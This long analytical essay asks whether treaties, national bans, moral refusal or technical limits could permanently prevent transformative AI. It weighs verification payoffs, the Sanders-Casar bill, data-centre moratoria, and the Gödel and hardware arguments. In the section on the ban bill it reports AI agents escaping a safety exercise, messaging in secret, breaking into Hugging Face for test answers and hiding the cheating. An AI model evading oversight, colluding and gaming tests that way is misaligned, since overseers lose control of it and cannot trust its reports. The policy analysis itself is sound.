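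The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such a framework could create an inspectorate that a later ban might use. The regional chip pools could complicate a ban by putting large clusters in more countries, but a few shared centres would be much easier to inspect than the same chips spread over hundreds of firms.

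Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, but so far neither has accepted a limit on how capable AI may become. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. That same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The two leaders will meet again in Miami in mid-December.

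### Would the United States and China ever agree?

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They think it would exist if leaders understood the danger, because governments already take strict precautions against risks such as nuclear accidents, which are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. MIRI adds that many policies look impossible until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly makes them possible.

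The events of 2026 give this argument only modest support. The Hugging Face hack was the kind of alarming incident that MIRI had in mind, and the declarations and the incident channel followed within months. Yet the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, still rejected global rules. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a prohibition, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments shouldn't wait for "another warning shot". A worse incident might change Trump's mind or his successor's, but it might also persuade each side that it has to control the technology before the other does.

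The industry is also divided. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of NVIDIA and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A government that wanted a ban would have some allies among the companies it restricted. But in September, several executives signed an agreement with Trump that relied mainly on self-regulation.

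Toby Ord favours an agreement between the United States and China, and he cites Cold War disarmament in response to the objection that this is naive. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now, yet they negotiated cuts to the weapons they relied on most. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads, with inspections to verify compliance.

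Ord's example is good evidence that enemies can make verifiable deals, but weaker evidence that they could make one to ban superintelligence. START took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, and at that pace talks that began now would end in 2035. It also left both countries with enough warheads to destroy each other, so a few hidden ones would have changed little, while a single hidden AI project could defeat a ban. Cutting a stockpile also saves money, whereas countries that stop AI development give up what may be the most valuable technology in history.

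### How good would the inspections have to be?

Grace's invented payoffs give a rough idea of how reliable inspections would need to be. If the chance of ruin is 10 per cent, a country that builds while its rival holds back can expect a payoff of 7. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of catching it in time, in which case it has spent 1 on the project and gained nothing. The expected payoff from cheating is then 7(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 7 − 8*q*, which is worse than holding back only when *q* is above 87.5 per cent. If other countries also impose sanctions that lower the cheat's payoff by 10, the threshold falls to about 39 per cent.

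Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect if the penalties are heavy and certain. But the same calculation favors cheating for a country that thinks the risk is negligible or expects its rivals to forgive it eventually. The calculation also covers only one decision to cheat, while a ban that lasts for generations has to deter every government that is ever tempted.

There are good reasons to think a frontier-scale project would struggle to stay hidden for long, at least while it needs frontier-scale hardware. A large data centre needs a lot of electricity, equipment and skilled staff, all of which intelligence services could notice, and the world's two most capable services would both be looking. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that no large secret state data centres existed yet.

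Every year of delay makes the task harder, because there are more chips in more places. China's efforts to make its own chips may also widen the bottleneck in chip supply that the draft depends on. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind, but said it was building up its own industry and had ordered few of the American chips it was allowed to buy. If China signed, inspectors could monitor its factories too, so export controls that push China towards self-sufficiency would be a much bigger problem for a coalition without it.

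Inspections also can't stop a country that breaks the agreement openly. The draft lets existing chips keep running approved models, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training almost immediately. Scher and colleagues admit that their more permissive design leaves little time to respond. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but far fewer countries would sign. They chose the version that keeps the chips because they thought strong verification and a real willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

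Some critics fear that this monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that states could abuse it, but argue that a race is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict what nuclear scientists publish. That comparison is fair for chip facilities, but less reassuring for a research ban that might have to reach any talented programmer if cheaper methods appeared. The comparison also becomes weaker the longer the ban has to last.

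### Countries that refuse to sign

A ban by the United States and China alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

They reply that few countries could resist the two largest powers acting together. Members would get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The companion treaty would deny non-members AI chips and the means of making them, and sanctions could follow. Most countries couldn't build frontier AI without imported chips, so this threat is more credible than it would be for a technology that anyone could develop from local materials.

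But the coalition would need complete success, because if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, the world would not survive a single exception. It has survived the four exceptions to nuclear non-proliferation cited in the companion treaty's notes. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it.

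The draft agreement's last resort is force, which could create the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state would be far riskier than bombing one in a small country with no powerful allies. It could start a war that kills more people than most AI accidents would, so a determined nuclear power might reasonably bet that nobody would dare. Scher and colleagues don't claim that their agreement would hold in every such case. They expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds despite the ban against the risk of abandoning the ban and building superintelligence themselves.

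## The case that national moratoria and moral refusal could prevent it

A country can stop AI development on its own territory without any other country's agreement. If each of the few countries able to build leading models stopped for its own reasons, development would halt worldwide without a treaty or the threat of air strikes. Researchers could also refuse to do the work because they think it is wrong, and voters could refuse to host the data centres. A halt in the United States would matter most, because its AI industry is the most advanced.

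### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Axios article *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an incident that became public in July. According to the office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios reported that the agents escaped during a safety exercise, broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to an assignment, and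 then tried to hide their cheating.

How much the bill would ban depends on its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Most writers call a system that only matches people AGI, so this wording would ban AGI too. The text they introduced on 23 September seems narrower. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

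On the narrower reading, a company could still build AI as capable as an ordinary professional and run a million copies of it, which might well transform the economy. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. A strict regulator might apply this ban to models that companies already run, since OpenAI's agents have tried to conceal what they were doing.

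The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, which is ten times MIRI's ceiling and a hundredth of Aguirre's. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department, and its approval before releasing an advanced system. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or help end it sooner by filling them quickly.

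The department would monitor leading systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government could also force companies to dissolve, a punishment known as the "corporate death penalty".

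Although the sponsors call the ban permanent, any later Congress could repeal it with an ordinary law, so it would in effect be a moratorium. It is also still far from passing. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and was still urging his colleagues to act, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January, so he and Casar will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

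### The moratorium on data centres

Sanders had tried a different approach in March with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. A site counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power per server rack.

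Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release and sharing the economic gains with workers. These laws would also have to forbid subsidies, protect consumers from higher electricity bills and let affected communities reject a data centre. One of them would have to end the moratorium explicitly. If Congress never agreed on such laws, the moratorium would continue, whereas the pause in the September bill could end without another vote.

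The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the moratorium was meant to give democracy time to catch up. The bill wouldn't close existing data centres, which already have a lot of computing power. If each H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a 20-megawatt site can hold about 14,000 of them. Running at half their peak speed, they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 16 days. Better algorithms would also let the same buildings train more capable models each year. A construction freeze would therefore slow AI down, perhaps a lot, but wouldn't stop it.

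The export clause could have a larger effect. It would ban the sale of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, and probably no country has laws that match the whole list. A national moratorium would then restrict AI development wherever it depended on American chips. Senators have shown little interest so far. The bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and Congress Docket's page on the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no action since.

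Local voters have gone further than Congress. In the elections of 3 November, they backed restrictions in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Giella later put the count at 46 of 47. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

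These votes show that public opposition can become law, at least locally. But voters complained mostly about water, electricity, noise and land, and in Texas also about a tax break projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. A company could address many of those complaints by supplying its own power, giving up the tax break or building in the next county. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone would still have reason to object after any of those changes.

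### What the polls measure

Several polls from 2026 show widespread unease about AI. The questions below are paraphrases from news reports, which don't give the exact wording or sample sizes.

| Pollster | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Americans | Building AI data centres in their area | 70% opposed, nearly half strongly | Giella |
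| Politico | Americans | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two in three said it was at least "moderate" | Giella |
| Bowling Green State University | Ohioans | A temporary ban on building new data centres | 71% in favour | Trapnell |
| AP-NORC and the University of Chicago | Americans | AI's environmental impact | 53% extremely or very concerned, up from 41% a year earlier | Cappelletti |

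None of these questions was about a permanent halt. The Ohio question was about a temporary ban, and people who oppose a data centre in their area may be happy to have one somewhere else. The Politico result comes closest to the concern behind the Sanders-Casar bill, but people can believe a risk exists without being willing to give up the technology. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would support a ban that meant giving up cheaper medicine or higher wages, and whether they would still support it if China kept developing AI.

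Opposition crosses party lines. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, have both campaigned against data centres. Toby Ord thinks that mass unemployment could eventually make slowing AI popular with voters. That is plausible, but voters who had lost their jobs might be satisfied with a share of the profits from AI, and transformative AI might already exist by the time unemployment was that high.

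### Ord's argument from moral change

Laws against building AI need inspectors to enforce them, and inspectors can't easily detect a few mathematicians working on better algorithms. In his July 2026 interview, Ord suggested that if researchers came to believe that building a certain kind of AI is deeply wrong, nobody would have to watch them, because they would no longer want to build it.

Ord thinks that people who write about AI underrate this possibility because they assume everyone pursues money and power. Between about 1880 and 1920, he says, intellectuals of every kind discussed eugenics and generally expected people to use the technology as soon as it existed. He thinks they would be bewildered to learn that we can now alter future generations genetically and hardly anyone does. He attributes this to a change in what people wanted ("We stopped wanting to do it"), not to government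 inspectors in every laboratory.

His other main example is women's suffrage in England. Men held nearly all the political power, and an economist who assumed they were selfish would have predicted they would keep it. They shared it partly because enough of them came to think that was right. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, remarked that economists can explain such a change afterwards by adding a taste for justice to people's preferences, but rarely think of this when making predictions.

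The example of women's suffrage is less helpful for a permanent halt. Campaigners could win the vote in one country at a time and keep what they had won. Swiss women couldn't vote in national elections until 1971, but that didn't stop women in England from voting. Every group capable of building transformative AI would have to accept a norm against it, because the norm fails if even one group builds it.

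Ord first applies his argument to a much smaller target, research into AI models whose reasoning nobody can read. Many models reason in ordinary written language before they answer, so people can check the reasoning for signs of trouble. Researchers may find ways to make models more capable by letting them reason in an unreadable form. Ord thinks this research could be among the most harmful ever done, and that anyone who does it should expect to be remembered as a villain. AI companies already seem reluctant to give up readable reasoning, and he wants to strengthen that reluctance through agreements between companies, research standards and protection for whistleblowers. He expects such a norm to become harder to break the longer it lasts.

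This norm seems achievable because companies could follow it by giving up only one method. To follow a norm against transformative AI, thousands of people would have to give up their careers, and their employers would have to give up most of their business.

### Will researchers refuse?

Some researchers want the law to stop them. Cappelletti reports that employees at leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity."

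But they were still working at those companies when they signed. Staying isn't necessarily hypocritical, since someone who works on safety may do more good inside the company, and one engineer's resignation wouldn't stop it. Still, it shows that people can disapprove of the work without refusing to do it. And when objectors leave, the staff who remain are, on average, more willing to continue. If 20,000 people have the skills for this research, a figure within Scher and colleagues' estimate, and nine in ten refuse, the remaining 2,000 are enough for at least one large laboratory. As AI systems do more of the research, a laboratory will need fewer willing people.

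Their employers have made promises too. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Each company also decides for itself whether its technology has outgrown its safeguards.

Other leaders say they would stop if everyone else did. The U.S. Senate bill on data centres cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. It quotes Dario Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. They have the preferences of players in a stag hunt, who would rather hold back together but won't do so alone. A national law could solve this problem between American companies by binding all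 of them at once, but it couldn't assure Hassabis or Amodei that China would hold back too.

The same bill cites the open letter of March 2023 in which more than 1,000 business leaders and scientists called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No pause followed, and one signatory, Elon Musk, now runs an AI company, xAI. More recently, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". The Business and Human Rights Centre reports a similar appeal to halt frontier AI (the most capable systems) in *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. These appeals may help create a norm, but so far the companies have been able to ignore them.

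### Why Ord prefers a moratorium

Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence rather than a pause because a moratorium would end only if society decided there was a compelling case for going ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build it.

He thinks it belongs there because they would be imposing an enormous risk on strangers. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He also argues that even if superintelligence were safe, Silicon Valley, or the West as a whole, would have no right to decide to build it before most of the world had seriously considered it. He thinks building it would be very hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

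Ord hasn't settled on what limit a moratorium should set. He mentions a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on their annual growth, and a limit on the use of AI in AI research. He accepts that a moratorium could backfire. Chips might pile up while it was in force, and many developers might wait just below the limit, ready to race as soon as the moratorium ended. But people might also get used to it and investors might lose interest, making it easier to maintain. He doesn't claim that it should last forever, and his test of majority support implies that it could end.

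### Work that moves abroad or into the military

Opponents of a national ban mostly argue that China would continue. In the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the American lead. Roll Call reports that some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary promises based on each company's tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't answer the objection about China.

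The objection is serious because Scher and colleagues expected a Chinese company to catch up in about six months. American researchers could also move to a country with looser laws and take their knowledge with them. Export controls would slow these researchers by keeping American chips out of such countries, but would also give China another reason to make its own chips.

A ban by the United States alone could still change what China wants to do, because it would remove the fear of losing the race. Under Grace's payoffs, a country whose rival has stopped can expect 9 − 20*p* from building alone, where *p* is the chance of ruin. Chinese leaders who put that chance at 60 per cent would expect to lose 3 and should stop too, while those who put it at 10 per cent would expect to gain 7 and should carry on. An American ban would work best if China's leaders were already very worried. It might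 also help to convince them of the danger, since a country that gives up a lead presumably believes its own warnings.

Work could also move into the military without leaving the country. The data-centre bill has no exemption for the armed forces, but lawmakers might demand one in return for their votes. A government that had banned private companies from building superintelligence could then hire their staff and continue in secret, reasoning that it needed to know what a rival might build. The congressional commission that proposed an AI Manhattan Project in 2024 already wanted the government to take a larger role. Ord thinks that the longer AI takes, the more likely national or international projects are to replace companies at the frontier.

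Moral refusal is probably weakest against a secret defence project. Voters can't object to a project they don't know about, and the scientists who join it will be those convinced by the case for national defence. A whistleblower could expose the project but would risk prison.

It is also uncertain whether a democracy would pass a ban. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, two other members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would only create voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, according to Common Dreams. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Because the public is concerned about AI, presidential hopefuls want to be seen addressing it, but so far they have mostly proposed oversight, which would allow development to continue.

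### What a halt made of national bans would need

Few countries can train leading models, so a halt could begin with very few laws. The United States and China would both have to pass one. To keep other countries from catching up, the countries that control the chip supply, mainly Taiwan (home of TSMC) and the Netherlands (home of ASML), would also have to refuse to supply anyone else.

Four national laws might then have much the same effect as a treaty, for as long as no other country could make advanced chips. The laws would have to cover military work and prohibit more than superintelligence. The Sanders-Casar bill would let chartered companies go on developing advanced AI, and Casar has said he is excited about the medical breakthroughs it could bring. A law against transformative AI would have to forbid some of those breakthroughs, or at least the systems most likely to produce them,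 and no one in Congress has proposed that.

All four countries would then have to keep their laws. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of repealing its law in any given year, independently of the others, and that one repeal is enough to end the halt. The chance that all four laws survive a century is 0.99 to the power of 400, or about 2 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for a single ban with the same annual risk. The odds would be better if the laws rested on a shared moral conviction, because the countries would then be more likely to keep or repeal them together.

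The number of countries that have to refuse would also grow as training became cheaper. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the compute it needs falls by two-thirds each year, the same run will cost about $17,000 in ten years, even if chips don't improve. A ban would slow that fall, but would have to stop it almost completely to keep the technology in the hands of a few governments. Otherwise, in countries without a ban, universities, small companies and eventually individuals would have to refuse as well.

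## The case that technical limits will prevent it

Bans and moral norms would be unnecessary if nobody could build transformative AI. Some philosophers and scientists think that no computer can match the human mind. Others accept that a computer could do so in principle, but think that physical limits will keep chips from getting much better. Many more people believe only that today's methods will soon run out of data, power, chips or suitable training tasks.

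People who expect technical limits to prevent AGI may all say it "will never happen", but they are predicting different things. If no computer can do what a mind does, the halt is permanent and nobody has to enforce it. A shortage of training data would halt progress only until somebody finds a method that needs less.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. Thirty years later, the philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

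1. A machine has a limited number of types of operation and starting assumptions. We can write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. Whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of that system.
2. For any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula that means, in effect, "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, the formula would be false, and a consistent system can't prove this kind of falsehood. So the formula is unprovable, and therefore true.
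3. The machine can't produce the formula as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is.
4. The machine is therefore not a complete model of the mind.

An engineer could add the formula to the machine as a new axiom, but that makes a different machine with a new unprovable formula.

The usual reply is that the third step assumes people know the system is consistent. Without knowing that, they can't tell that the formula is true. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if we are machines, we can't prove ours either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem with Lucas before the paper came out. Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them,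 and that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But that assumption could be false even if we need it.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that the rules of a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to write down the matching formula. People could then be machines that never discover their own blind spot. C. H. Whiteley suggested that Lucas has a blind spot too, and offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can agree with.

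The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, and his 1994 version relies on soundness, the property of proving only truths. Suppose a formal system *F* captures all of my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so *F* is sound, and it stays sound if I add the assumption that I am *F*. I can then see that the Gödel formula of this enlarged system is true. But I am supposed to be that system, which can't prove the formula, so *F* must not capture all of my reasoning.

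Critics mostly attack the claim that we know our own reasoning is sound. Drew McDermott cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Penrose replied that only "unassailable" truths count, not slips that mathematicians can correct. McDermott found this too vague, and it seems to let Penrose decide afterwards which beliefs were unassailable.

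Penrose also concluded that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Even if he is right, transformative AI could still be possible, because engineers might learn to build devices that use the same physics.

Lucas accepted that a machine could reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though no single machine could reproduce every piece, and that a machine could do most things much better than a person. He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction might begin "to have a mind of its own", although he would no longer call it a machine. The name doesn't matter to the question of a permanent halt. A system that designs new medicines and power stations could transform the world without ever asserting its own Gödel formula.

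### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), make a broader claim. They think that machines will never have even the general intelligence of a crow. In simplified form, they argue as follows:

1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
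3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. An AGI is therefore impossible.

They claim only that nobody can use the laws of physics to calculate what the brain will do, not that the brain breaks those laws. A complex system's next behaviour may depend on its whole history, and averaging its past behaviour loses information. A statistical model fitted to old data will therefore fail on new data. The second edition, published in 2025, keeps the core argument.

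The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), replies that they have shown only that current mathematical techniques can't produce artificial general intelligence. At a crucial point they write that complex systems don't suit "any known type of mathematical model", but an unknown type might still suit them. He also notes that the complex-systems specialists they cite disagree with them and call such systems "algorithmic".

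Rapaport's other objection is that an AGI doesn't have to emulate a brain. An emulation copies how something works in detail, whereas a simulation only has to give the same results. Most AI researchers would be happy with a simulation, and a rough one might be enough. People can't predict the road perfectly when they drive, and a machine that can't either could probably drive as well as they do.

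The third step looks doubtful even for someone who wants to copy a brain. A weather simulation can produce realistic storms without being able to predict whether it will rain in Leeds a year from today. Similarly, a copied brain might soon have different thoughts from the original and still be intelligent.

Language models have also made the second step hard to defend. Landgrebe and Smith thought that mastery of language was necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that conversation machines were bound to fail. Today's models hold long conversations without emulating a human brain. Whether AI transforms the world depends on what it can do, even if sceptics are right that these models don't really understand what they write.

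Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but they have no law against intelligence comparable to the conservation of energy, which rules out every perpetual motion machine of the classic kind, however clever the design. General intelligence also already exists in nature, in about eight billion human brains, while no one has ever found a perpetual motion machine there.

### The argument that learning is intractable

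A more recent argument uses complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on examples. She has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Her program only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and her method doesn't have to produce such a program every time.

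Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this task is intractable. Their proof uses a puzzle known as Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives questions paired with yes-or-no answers, and is promised that either a short, fast program gets every answer right or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that, on standard assumptions, this puzzle is intractable, meaning that the work grows so quickly with the size of the questions that no computer could keep up.

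Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it several times on the puzzle's questions and answers, then test the best resulting program on fresh questions. If that program did clearly better than chance, the perfect program would have to exist. If it didn't, the perfect program would almost certainly not exist. A fast learning method would therefore let us solve the puzzle quickly. Since the puzzle has no fast solution, no such method can exist.

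They conclude that the AI systems of the next few decades will be "decoys", which seem human only until somebody tests them rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. Ingenia has to learn from human behaviour, but the puzzle can contain any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Her method might work on people and fail on the puzzle, because human behaviour has a lot of structure that makes it easier to learn. For example, someone playing chess almost always makes a legal move.

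Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". The proof still works after this change, so it would also show that no computer can learn to sort the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, though computers learned to do that more than a decade ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

This reply is convincing. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but not that human behaviour is among the things no method can learn. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that some method can learn it, either. A better proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that some learning methods suit some problems unusually well.

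Even a correct proof that machines can't behave like people might not rule out transformative AI, because a machine doesn't have to behave like a person to cure diseases or run factories.

### Dettmers on the limits of hardware

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods of running large models on cheaper chips, bases his case on hardware in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He thinks most predictions about AI ignore the time and energy it takes to move data.

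Before a chip can combine two numbers, it has to move them to the same place. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic much more efficient, but they help less with moving the numbers. Dettmers gives the example of caches, the memories built into a processor. Large caches use the same technology as small ones but are slower because they are further from the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. He says that memory already takes up almost all the space on a chip. NVIDIA could easily fit in more arithmetic units, but they would have no data to process.

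His second point is that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Researchers find the best ideas in a field early, and most later ones only refine them. For years this hardly mattered in AI because GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, were improving exponentially too. Dettmers thinks their performance per dollar stopped improving around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on tricks that work only once, such as storing each number in 16 bits, then 8, then 4.

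In December 2025 he therefore expected only one or two more years of progress from scaling, which means training larger models on more data and chips. He thought that improvements in how racks of chips work together would run out in 2026 or 2027. He also thought a superintelligence couldn't escape these limits, because its attempts to improve itself would have diminishing returns too.

If Dettmers is right about chips, AI will become much more expensive to improve, so progress will slow. But that slowdown could come before or after somebody builds transformative AI.

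He also sets a high bar for AGI by requiring that it be able to do physical work. He doubts that robots will ever do much more of this work than they do now, because factories have already automated the profitable tasks and data from the physical world are expensive to collect. Under Karnofsky's definition, however, an AI that did all the work of human scientists could be transformative even if it never did household chores.

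Dettmers's own research suggests that better software can make up for a shortage of chips. In a January 2026 account of his work, he describes a small model that could fix almost none of the bugs in a standard programming test. It often misspelled the names of the functions it was looking for and left out the tags needed to use its tools. By correcting these errors automatically and making the model more robust, he raised its score to 24 per cent, about the same as GPT-4o with the tools of that time. His team later built a stronger coding agent with 32 GPUs, and he says that other laboratories can reproduce its baseline for $500. These results show that cheap fixes can add a lot of ability, but not that the best models can keep improving without more hardware, because the small models were mostly catching up with larger ones.

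### How far chips are from the physical limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (about 300 K), this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts and can perform 990 trillion FLOP a second, so each FLOP takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is roughly 240 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. But each FLOP erases many bits, because a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has to produce and then erase a long series of intermediate results. The number depends on the circuit's design, so the table shows several possibilities.

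| Bits erased per FLOP | Minimum energy per FLOP | Energy an H100 uses, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 240 million times |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules | 2.4 million times |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 240,000 times |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules | 24,000 times |

Even in the last row, the laws of physics would allow a chip 24,000 times as efficient as an H100. Engineers will never get all of that, because circuits that run close to the limit make too many errors and moving data also takes energy. But the limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run its calculations backwards, could in principle use less energy, though nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

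Dettmers could still be right that GPUs have little room left to improve. In that case the obstacle is engineering and cost, and a different kind of chip might overcome it.

### What the brain proves

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s would use about 8 million kilowatt-hours, more than 2,000 times as much, if the chips ran at half their peak speed and each needed 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

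The human brain is proof that human-level intelligence is physically possible and can run on about 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as five million brains. If engineers could build a machine a thousandth as efficient as a brain, the same data centre could run 5,000 of them day and night.

Transformative AI may not require better chips. Nobody knows how much computing the brain does, but in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would be enough to match it. That is about the peak speed of a single H100 chip. If he is right, we already have the hardware and lack only the right software.

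But the brain doesn't prove that a digital computer can think. Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith agree that brains are physical but deny that a computer can reproduce what brains do. The brain also doesn't prove that people will ever find the right design. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, and every child inherits the result. The 3,500 kilowatt-hours don't account for that evolution.

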